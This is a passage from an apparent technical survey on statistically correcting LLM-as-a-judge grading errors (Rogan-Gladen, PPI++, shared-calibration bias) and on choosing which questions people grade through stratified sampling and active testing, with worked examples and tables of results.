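The formula can also give impossible estimates, such as a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70, or 0.871, and its specificity was 91/94, or 0.968. The study applied the correction to results from a set of 65,704 pairs. A grader with that specificity marks 3.2% of pairs as similar even when none are, so any recorded share below 3.2% gives a negative estimate, which the study replaced with zero. The study lists as a limitation its assumption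 that both rates stayed the same across all the pairs.

### What the correction costs

An evaluator estimates p from n automatic grades, q1 from m1 calibration responses that people marked correct, and q0 from m0 that they marked incorrect. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + t² q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − t)² q0(1 − q0)/m0] / J²

The first term comes from the limited number of automatic grades, and the other two come from the limited size of the calibration set. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. A J of 0.8 multiplies the variance by about 1.6, and a J of 0.2 multiplies it by 25.

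Suppose the evaluator in the example has 1,000 automatic grades and a separate calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses. The three terms are 0.000236, 0.000380 and 0.000110, which add up to 0.000726. Dividing by 0.64 gives 0.00113, and the square root is 0.0337, so the standard error is about 3.4 points.

That is no better than ignoring the automatic grader. If people graded 200 randomly chosen responses and the evaluator reported the share marked correct, the standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), which is also 3.4 points. The uncorrected score has the same typical error, since a bias of 3 points and a standard error of 1.5 combine to 3.4. But its interval is much too narrow, and collecting more automatic grades would not reduce its bias.

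Adding automatic grades reduces the corrected score's standard error, but never below the 2.8 points that come from the calibration set. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops tests of whether a model meets a required standard, reports a significant gap in performance between tests that use estimates of the grader's error rates and an ideal test that uses the true rates.

Building the calibration set may also take more than 200 human grades. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that nobody knows which responses are incorrect until a person has graded them. When 35% of responses are incorrect, finding 100 incorrect ones takes about 286 human grades on average. Using all 286 grades to estimate accuracy directly would give a standard error of 2.8 points, so the even split makes sense mainly when a suitable calibration set already exists.

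Lee and colleagues propose a better split. When both error rates are small, the best ratio is approximately:

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

The evaluator first grades a small pilot set, such as ten correct and ten incorrect responses, to estimate rough error rates, then uses them to calculate the split. In the example, the formula gives 76 incorrect and 124 correct responses, because the model gets most questions right and so an error in the sensitivity affects the corrected score more. The standard error falls only from 3.37 to 3.28 points. The reduction is larger when the two error rates differ widely or the model's accuracy is far from 50%.

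*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, makes a similar adjustment to the recorded score, and shifts the centre slightly. In the example, this later interval runs from about 59% to 72%. In their simulations with 200 calibration responses, it contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried.

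An unbiased estimate can still rank models less accurately than a biased one. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. They used language models to predict the votes and ranked six models by how often each won. The table shows how often this ranking exactly matched the ranking from human votes, over 100 random splits of the data.

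| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's errors did not usually change the order of the models, so a correction based on few votes mostly added noise, but the correction helped when there was more calibration data. An evaluator who only wants a ranking may do better with a good grader's raw scores than with scores corrected using a small calibration set.

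If automatic grades are free and unlimited, the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have lower variance than human grading alone. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, this requires both to exceed about 0.854 and the tested model's accuracy not to be too close to 0 or 100%. If both are 0.9, the corrected estimate has lower variance for accuracies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues assessed using Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another comparison of models' responses. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs of tested model and judge in Choi and colleagues' study met a similar condition.

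### Getting more from the human grades

A random calibration set contains information that the Rogan-Gladen estimator doesn't use. If people mark 69% of 200 randomly chosen responses correct, then 69% is itself an estimate of the model's accuracy, but the estimator uses their grades only to estimate the grader's error rates.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the human grades more directly. It measures how far the grader's average is from the human average on the calibration set and subtracts that difference from the recorded score on the other responses. *PPI++* (2023) adds a setting, λ, that controls how much the automatic grades count:

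estimate = h + λ(p_other − p_cal)

Here h is the share of the calibration set that people marked correct, p_cal is the share of the same set that the automatic grader accepted, and p_other is the share of the other responses that it accepted. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human grades, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a useless grader gets almost no weight. In large samples, the estimate is therefore never worse than one based on human grades alone.

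Suppose people mark 138 of the 200 calibration responses correct, or 69%, and the grader accepts 65% of the same responses but only 62% of the other 1,000. The calibration set seems to contain a slightly higher share of correct responses than the other 1,000, so the estimate should be lower than 69%. With λ = 0.64, the best value for this example, PPI++ gives 0.69 + 0.64 × (0.62 − 0.65), or about 67%.

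*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the same estimate by a different method, based on the efficient influence function. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to the estimator with the lowest variance achievable in large samples under given assumptions. Here, that estimator replaces each automatic grade with the probability that a response with that grade is correct, then averages these probabilities.

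In the example, 94.4% of the responses the grader accepts are correct (0.585 out of 0.62), as are 17.1% of those it rejects (0.065 out of 0.38). An accepted response therefore counts as 0.944 and a rejected one as 0.171. The grader accepts 62% of responses, so the average is 0.62 × 0.944 + 0.38 × 0.171, or 0.65. The evaluator estimates the 94.4% and 17.1% from the calibration set.

The gap between those chances, 0.772, also determines the best λ, which is 0.64. This is the gap multiplied by 1,000/1,200, the share of responses that only the automatic grader has graded. For right-or-wrong grades, the two methods are equivalent in large samples. The table compares their standard errors for the model with 65% accuracy, using 1,000 automatic grades and 200 separate human-graded responses.

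| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human grades only, random responses | 3.37 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses | 3.37 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random calibration set | 3.27 |
| PPI | 2.70 |
| PPI++ or influence-function estimator | 2.35 |

If the 200 responses are part of the 1,000 rather than added to them, the last figure is 2.40. Matching that with human grades alone would take about 400 grades. Switching from Rogan-Gladen to PPI++ therefore helps much more than adjusting the split of the calibration set, and it requires no further grading.

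Chen and colleagues prove that the order of the last three rows holds generally when the calibration set is random and the samples are large. They also ran simulations with 2,000 responses, of which people had graded 1%, 5% or 10%. The intervals for PPI++ and the influence-function estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, a J of only 0.2, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those for PPI++ and the influence-function estimator.

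They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and they used 10% for calibration. Their judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, whose estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, PPI++ and the influence-function estimator gave 90% intervals that averaged 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which covers most of the possible 100-point range.

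Those judges contributed very little, however. Without any automatic grades, about 49 human votes on an evenly matched pair would give a 90% interval roughly 23 points wide. PPI++ did well here mainly because it could fall back on the human votes.

With very few human grades, accepting a small bias can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but limits the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human grades. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all responses alike. Handling responses separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest human grades.

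### Borrowed calibration sets

Lee and colleagues know that other methods have lower variance, but they prefer Rogan-Gladen because it allows the share of correct answers in the calibration set to differ from the share in the responses under test. This matters when an evaluator reuses human grades from an older model, or deliberately collects extra wrong answers to study the grader's mistakes.

Suppose the calibration responses come from an older model with 80% accuracy and the new model's accuracy is 65%. The grader's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 on both, so it accepts 74% of the old responses and 62% of the new ones. Rogan-Gladen still gives 65%, because it uses the old data only to estimate the grader's error rates. PPI adds the 6-point gap between the old model's human and automatic scores to the new model's automatic score and gets 68%. PPI++ has the lowest variance of the three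 when the calibration set is random, but it has the largest bias here. It starts from the old model's 80% and, with λ at about 0.55, lowers it only to about 73%.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They fixed the test accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy of the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

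The two papers recommend different estimators but agree on the mathematics. PPI++ assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the responses under test, while Rogan-Gladen assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the responses under test. If people can grade a random sample of the new model's responses, the PPI++ assumption holds by design and PPI++ is the better choice.

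PPI++ loses its advantage if the only human grades come from another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that removing the bias of PPI++ in this case would require setting λ to 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the example, λ would be 1.25, and the corrected score would be 0.80 − 1.25 × 0.12 = 0.65. The evaluator must then assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models.

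### When error rates differ between models

That trust is often misplaced. The rule-based graders described earlier rejected far more correct answers from some models than from others because of their formatting. Language model judges can be biased in similar ways. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example of a judge that favours long responses. The judge scores two versions of a feedback tool, one of which writes more plainly and briefly. On 60 items, the average scores differ by only 0.08 points out of 25, so the versions appear to tie, but the judge's preference for length may be hiding a real difference. As a remedy, the paper suggests having a person label 15 items from each version without knowing which version wrote them.

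Fiedler studied what happens when an evaluator ignores this problem and applies one model's calibration to another. If model A's accuracy is t and the error rates come from model B, the bias in A's corrected accuracy is:

bias = [t(q1 of A − q1 of B) − (1 − t)(q0 of A − q0 of B)] / (J of B)

Suppose models A and B both have 65% accuracy and the grader's specificity is 0.9 on each, but its sensitivity is 0.85 on A and 0.9 on B. If the evaluator corrects both scores with error rates measured on B, the bias in A's score is 0.65 × (−0.05) / 0.8, where 0.8 is the grader's J on B (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A therefore appears about 4 points worse than B. If J were 0.4, the same difference in sensitivity would make A appear about 8 points worse. A larger calibration set from B would narrow the confidence interval but not reduce the bias.

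In Fiedler's simulation, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other, and the grader's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model. The first series of tests varied the grader's overall quality while keeping J 0.05 higher on the better model. Rogan-Gladen intervals with shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely, even at moderate values of J. The second series kept J at 0.3 on the weaker model and increased the gap in J between the models from 0 to 0.3. At the largest gap, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. The coverage of PPI++ with separate calibration for each model stayed close to 95% in the first series and was comparatively stable in the second.

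Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, where the stored answer letters give the true grades. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed. They had no reference answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration, about 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology.

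| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct responses but fewer than 3% of Qwen 2.5's. They also accepted more than half of Gemma 3's incorrect responses.

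The next table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The true lead was 0.3 points in mathematics and 4.8 in biology. The shared Rogan-Gladen correction used human grades of only Qwen 2.5's responses. PPI++ used the same total number of grades, split between the two models, while the separate Rogan-Gladen correction used twice as many.

| Subject and judge | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
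|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

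In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the uncorrected scores put it well behind, and the shared correction put it much further behind. Shared calibration divides the recorded difference by J, so Mistral Large's difference of −12.7 points, with a J of 0.38, became about −33. This division would restore a true difference that the judge's errors had shrunk, but here those errors had created the difference, and the division enlarged it.

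The mathematics results are perhaps more worrying, because the first table shows no clear sign of a problem. Both intervals for the difference in J include zero, yet the shared correction wrongly gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead with either judge. With Mistral Large as the judge, Fiedler's formula predicts that shared calibration lowers Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by 5.4 points, which is most of the error in that estimate. About 430 human-graded responses from each model were too few to reveal the mismatch, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that sharing calibration is safe.

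In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 5. Doubling the number of human grades barely changed the estimates but narrowed the intervals, and both intervals then excluded the true lead. PPI++ gives weak judges little weight, so these estimates depend mostly on the human-graded third, which probably happened to contain questions that suited Gemma 3. Fiedler used a single random split, and another might have given a more accurate result.

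A judge can also get the difference between two models nearly right while getting both of their scores badly wrong. In Fiedler's additional results on law, Mistral Large, as the judge, scored Gemma 3 at 72% and Qwen 2.5 at 70%, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Gemma 3's recorded lead of 2.5 points was almost exactly right because the judge inflated both scores by 39 points. PPI++ estimated the two accuracies at 37% and 36%.

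Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its interval. Evaluators then need to justify sharing calibration across models and make weaker claims when J is low, whichever estimator they use. Checking whether calibration can be shared requires human grades for every model's answers, which reduces the savings from sharing.

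These judges were much weaker than good matchers. Their J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across the four subjects, while a matcher that grades 97% of both correct and incorrect responses properly has a J of 0.94. Errors as large as those in biology are therefore unlikely with a good matcher and sound references. But a high J only limits how much the correction magnifies a mismatch; it doesn't remove the mismatch. If that matcher accepted 97% of one model's correct answers and 92% of another's, shared calibration would still underestimate the second model's accuracy by about 3.5 points at a true accuracy of 65%, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

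## Choosing which questions to grade

Correcting a grader's errors requires human grades, and on specialist questions each grade takes an expert's time. An evaluator who can collect only 100 grades wants to spend them on the 100 questions that reveal the most about the model. Methods that choose those questions deliberately are called active testing, and papers on them call each human grade a label. These methods assume that every label is correct, so estimator error is the only error left to reduce.

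### Uniform and stratified sampling

The baseline is uniform sampling, in which every question is equally likely to be chosen. Researchers usually evaluate other schemes by their relative MSE, which is a scheme's mean squared error divided by that of uniform sampling with the same number of labels. A relative MSE of 0.8 means the scheme's mean squared error is 20% lower than uniform sampling's.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, a model correctly answers 450 of the 500 easy ones and 200 of the 500 hard ones. Its accuracy is 65%, and a uniform sample of 100 questions estimates this with a standard error of 4.5 points. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the mix of easy and hard questions. A sample with 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, for example, tends to overestimate the model's accuracy.

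Stratified sampling removes this kind of luck. The evaluator divides the pool into strata, which are groups of questions of similar expected difficulty, and draws a uniform sample from each. The estimate weights each stratum's result by its share of the pool:

estimate = Σ (N_h / N) × a_h

Here N is the size of the pool, N_h is the number of questions in stratum h, and a_h is the share of correct responses among the m_h that the evaluator grades there. The variance is:

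variance = Σ (N_h / N)² × S_h² × (1/m_h − 1/N_h)

S_h is the standard deviation of the true grades in the stratum. For right-or-wrong grades, it is about √(t_h(1 − t_h)), where t_h is the model's true accuracy on the stratum. It peaks at 0.5 when the model gets half the questions right and is zero when the model gets them all right or all wrong.

The simplest way to divide the labels is in proportion to the size of each stratum. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, also gives more labels to strata where the grades vary more. With M labels in total, it sets:

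m_h = M × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j

The sum in the denominator runs over all the strata. In the example, S_h is about 0.30 for the easy questions and 0.49 for the hard ones, so 38 labels go to the easy stratum and 62 to the hard one. The table compares the schemes and includes a deliberately bad allocation.

| Scheme | Easy questions graded | Hard questions graded | Standard error, in points | Relative MSE |
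|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 50 | about 50 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| Stratified, proportional | 50 | 50 | 3.9 | 0.73 |
| Stratified, Neyman | 38 | 62 | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| Stratified, bad allocation | 90 | 10 | 7.8 | 2.97 |

Most of the improvement here comes from stratifying, and Neyman allocation adds little. A stratum where the model gets 90% right still has a standard deviation of 0.3, more than half the maximum, so it still gets a substantial share of the labels. Neyman allocation helps much more when some strata are almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Stratifying helps more when the evaluator can better predict which questions the model will get wrong. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) groups images by predicted model performance and reports efficiency gains of up to tenfold over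 random sampling.

Even the bad allocation gives an unbiased estimate. Within a stratum, every question has the same chance of selection, so the sample's accuracy equals the stratum's accuracy on average. Weighting those averages by N_h/N then gives the pool accuracy, however many labels each stratum received. The argument needs at least one label in every stratum, because otherwise some questions could never influence the estimate. A poor guess about difficulty therefore makes the estimate noisier without pushing it in either direction. (With only one label in a stratum, however, the evaluator cannot measure how much the grades vary there, and so cannot calculate a standard error in the usual way.)

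### Finding the standard deviations

Neyman allocation requires S_h, which is unknown before grading. Choi and colleagues therefore run a pilot, in which they grade ten responses from each stratum and estimate its accuracy as (correct + ½) / (pilot size + 1). This formula keeps the estimated standard deviation above zero, so a stratum with ten correct responses out of ten gets a value of 0.21 and still receives some of the remaining labels. With five strata, though, the pilot uses 50 labels, most of a budget of 70. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead updates its variance estimates as labels arrive and uses them to choose the next stratum.

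Using pilot labels to decide where to label next can bias the accuracy estimate. Suppose the model's accuracy on a stratum is 90%. If all ten pilot responses are correct, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the lucky result keeps most of its influence. If only seven are correct, the stratum gets many more labels, which dilute the unlucky result. Pooling all the labels therefore slightly overestimates the accuracy on average. One way to avoid this is to calculate separate estimates from the pilot and the later sample, and combine them with weights fixed in advance.

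### Giving each question its own probability

Stratified sampling treats all the questions in a stratum alike. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method under that name. The method gives each question its own acquisition probability, which is the chance that the sampler chooses it next.

Kossen and colleagues work with the model's loss, which can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, making the average loss the error rate. The ideal acquisition probability is proportional to the loss. The sampler would then choose only wrong answers, and a single one, properly weighted, would be enough to calculate the exact error rate. That would require knowing the grades already, so they use a surrogate model to predict them. If the surrogate predicts a 50% chance that one answer is wrong and a 5% chance that another is, the sampler is ten times as likely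 to choose the first.

A plain average of the results would overestimate the error rate, because the sample contains too many likely mistakes. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, corrects this by giving more weight to the questions that were less likely to enter the sample. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, define it as:

estimated error rate = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m

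v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th question chosen, and q_m is the sampler's probability of choosing it from the N − m + 1 remaining questions. Under uniform sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1 and LURE becomes the ordinary average.

The estimator is unbiased only if every remaining question has some chance of being selected. If the sampler can never select any question from a group that contains 20 of the model's 350 wrong answers, the estimated error rate will average 33% instead of 35%.

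Giving a question a very small chance of selection avoids the bias but can make the estimate vary widely between samples. Suppose the evaluator grades 100 of 1,000 questions, and the first one chosen had a tenth of its uniform probability. Its weight is about 9, so a wrong answer adds 9 points to the estimated error rate instead of the 1 point it would add under uniform sampling. At a hundredth of the uniform probability, the weight is about 90. A correct answer adds nothing because its loss is zero. The large errors therefore come from questions that the model gets wrong even though the surrogate assigned a high probability to a correct answer. Most samples include none of these questions and slightly underestimate the error rate, while a few include one and greatly overestimate it.

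Accepting the bias of an unweighted average sometimes gives a more accurate estimate than weighting to correct it. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage sampler that chose a cluster of similar questions and then a question within it. The product of the two probabilities was sometimes tiny. On a set of biomedical questions, the weighted estimate had more than three times the error of a plain average of the same kind of sample, and was also less accurate than random sampling.

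### Active testing with a fixed surrogate

Kossen and colleagues recommend retraining the surrogate as labels arrive, which is impractical when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) replaced the training with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They put 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, or 5 for MMLU's longer questions, and never updated the surrogate, so it had to process each question in the pool only once.

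The targets and surrogates were Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and smaller Gemma 3 models. All the tasks were text classification: judging the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, separating subjective from objective sentences, detecting hate speech, and choosing the right letter on MMLU. The target answered with a single token, and its loss depended on how much probability it gave to the correct label. The sampler favoured texts on which the surrogate's and target's predictions disagreed.

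The main experiment used the first four tasks, with Llama 2 as both target and surrogate. Active testing lowered the squared error by a median of 32% across tasks, targets, surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target. For the 70B model on financial news, with examples in its prompt and a budget of 100 labels, a 7B surrogate lowered the error by 38% and a 70B surrogate by 51%. Berrada and colleagues also found that the surrogate's uncertainty could replace the comparison with the target, so the target needed to answer only the sampled questions.

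A weak surrogate removes the benefit. When the 7B model, which answered only 42% of MMLU questions correctly, was used to choose questions for testing the 70B model, the error with 100 labels was 23% higher than with uniform sampling. With Gemma 3 4B, which answered 58% correctly, the error was 17% lower than with uniform sampling. Mislabelled data also caused a failure when the surrogate was strong. To limit the damage from bad predictions, Berrada and colleagues raised every acquisition probability to at least a tenth of the uniform probability, which keeps the weights below about 10.

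An evaluator who runs active testing only once also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate this with a bootstrap, which reuses one sample to imitate many. They take the weighted losses from the run, draw the same number at random with replacement, and average the draws. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages to estimate the mean squared error. In the paper's introduction, they report that approximate 95% intervals for that error contained its true value 88% of the time. In the detailed results, the figure is around 94% for most runs once they had at least 100 labels.

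The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here, because each choice of question depends on the earlier ones. It also cannot account for a heavily weighted wrong answer that the sampler has not yet drawn, so its estimate of uncertainty may be smallest when the surrogate has misjudged such an answer.

### Stratifying by the surrogate's disagreement with itself

Liu and colleagues first tried to adapt Berrada and colleagues' approach to models that write out full answers. They averaged the surrogate's uncertainty over every token it generated. The adapted method did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks.

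They give two reasons why this uncertainty measure fails. First, uncertainty over tokens reflects variety in wording as well as doubt about the answer. A surrogate that might write either "45" or "The answer is 45" appears uncertain even if it is sure of the number. Second, language models tend to be overconfident, so the scores fall in a narrow range and differ little between easy and hard questions.

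Semantic entropy deals with the first problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. But LURE still failed when Liu and colleagues used it with semantic entropy, and they concluded that the weights were at fault. The surrogate and the target often had difficulty with different questions, and whenever the surrogate gave a low probability to a question that was hard for the target, a large weight magnified the mistake.

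Their own method therefore returns to strata. It has four steps.

**Generating signals.** The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times, and a program groups the equivalent answers. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

self-consistency = the share of answers in the largest group

Suppose seven of the ten answers to a problem are 45, two are 60 and one is 36. The semantic entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms, and the self-consistency is 0.7. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0 and the self-consistency is 1.

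**Forming strata.** The method puts all questions with zero entropy into a base stratum. It then sorts the rest by entropy and divides them into four equal strata.

**Allocating labels.** Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation of the target's grades, which is unknown. Liu and colleagues replace it with a proxy based on p_h, the average self-consistency in stratum h:

m_h ∝ N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

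The square root is the standard deviation the grades would have if the target's accuracy equalled the surrogate's self-consistency. The two can differ because a surrogate can give the same wrong answer ten times, and the offset of 0.75 protects against such cases. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions has 400 in the base stratum and 150 in each of four others, whose average self-consistencies are 0.9, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45. With 100 labels, the rule gives 30 to the base stratum and 16, 18, 18 and 18 to the others, whereas proportional allocation would give 40 to the base stratum and 15 to each of the others. Without the offset, the base stratum would get only the required minimum of one.

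The offset keeps the number of labels per question fairly even across strata. The square root is at most 0.5, so apart from rounding, no stratum can get more than 1.67 (1.25/0.75) times as many labels per question as another.

**Estimating accuracy.** The evaluator draws the allotted number of questions uniformly from each stratum, grades the target's responses, and combines the stratum results using the weights N_h/N. The estimate is unbiased for the reason given earlier. In the example, each graded question in the base stratum has a weight of 1.33 relative to uniform sampling, and the others have weights between 0.83 and 0.94. A wrong answer that the surrogate did not expect therefore shifts the estimate at most 1.33 times as much as it would under uniform sampling, whereas LURE might multiply its effect by 9.

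### How much the method saves

Liu and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Redux (a corrected set of MMLU questions), MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and MMBench, which contains questions about images. In each test, the surrogate was a cheaper model from the same family. With 70 labels, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28%, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. The next table shows how many labels each approach needed to reach the same error.

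| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Liu and colleagues' method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9%. The number of labels saved ranges from 8 to 74, so the saving matters most where each label is expensive. Generating the surrogate's ten answers per question adds a cost, but a small one if the surrogate is much cheaper than the target.

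Liu and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by varying them one at a time on MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target. They averaged the relative MSE over five budgets from 50 to 800 labels. With the strata fixed, changing how labels were allocated made a clear difference to this average.

| Allocation | Average relative MSE |
|---|---|
| Proportional to stratum size | 91.4% |
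| Equal number per stratum | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Self-consistency proxy with offset | 83.7% |
| Neyman, using the target's true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Stratifying with proportional allocation lowered the error by about 9%, and the proxy lowered it by about 8 points more. Knowing the true standard deviations would have lowered it by only 1 more point. Further improvement would therefore have to come mainly from better strata, which would require a surrogate whose difficulties are closer to the target's.

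The other choices mattered less. The average was 83.7% with five strata, 88.5% with two and 85.5% with eight. Offsets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all gave about 84%, while an offset of 5, which made the allocation nearly proportional, gave 87.6%. Giving the zero-entropy questions their own stratum was 1 point better than dividing all the questions into five equal groups.

Differences as small as 1 point may be chance, because each relative MSE comes from 3,000 simulated draws and is uncertain by roughly 3 points at a single budget. With 100 labels, for example, the relative MSE was 80.7% for the proxy and 85.7% for the true Neyman allocation, although the Neyman allocation is optimal and no other allocation can really beat it by 5 points. The proxy's advantage over proportional allocation is too large and too consistent to be chance.

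### From parsed answers to free text

The tested models wrote free-form text, and Liu and colleagues used each benchmark's official program to parse every response to a canonical answer. All four benchmarks are usually multiple-choice tests, so that answer was presumably an option letter in most cases. Parsing failed on less than 1% of responses in each pool. Using parsed answers also made semantic entropy simpler to compute, because two answers were equivalent exactly when their parsed forms were the same. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the original method groups open-ended answers with natural-language inference, using a model to judge whether one text implies another. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work because "evaluation noise can obscure estimator error".

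Generative Active Testing also avoids free text, by turning each question into a true-or-false task. GPT-4o combines the question with the option to which the tested model assigns the second-highest probability. If a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and the runner-up is vitamin D, the statement becomes "A deficiency of vitamin D causes scurvy." The model's uncertainty about such statements is easier to compare across questions than its uncertainty over options that differ from question to question. The sampler uses this uncertainty to set the acquisition probabilities, and LURE produces the estimate.

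On three sets of medical and science questions, the best version lowered the error by about 40% on average compared with random sampling. Simpler measures of the model's uncertainty roughly doubled the error. These figures are averages of only ten runs, far fewer than Liu and colleagues' 3,000. The method handles only multiple-choice answers, which Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues list as a limitation, so it does not yet cover free-form responses either.

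A later method reduces the number of responses a model must generate, rather than the number of questions it must answer. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's average chance of success when it answers every question several times. After a short pilot, the method gives more attempts to questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Compared with giving every question the same number of attempts, this lowered the variance of the estimate by 12.8% on average with 8 attempts per question and by 33.6% with 64. The method suits benchmarks with automatic grading, because every attempt needs a grade.

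Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on free text in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used existing human judgments of 19 question-answering systems, each of which had answered the same 1,000 questions and cited evidence. They aimed to estimate how many of a system's answers its cited evidence supported, using 250 human labels. They formed ten strata from an automatic score and compared proportional allocation with an approximate Neyman allocation based on the same score.

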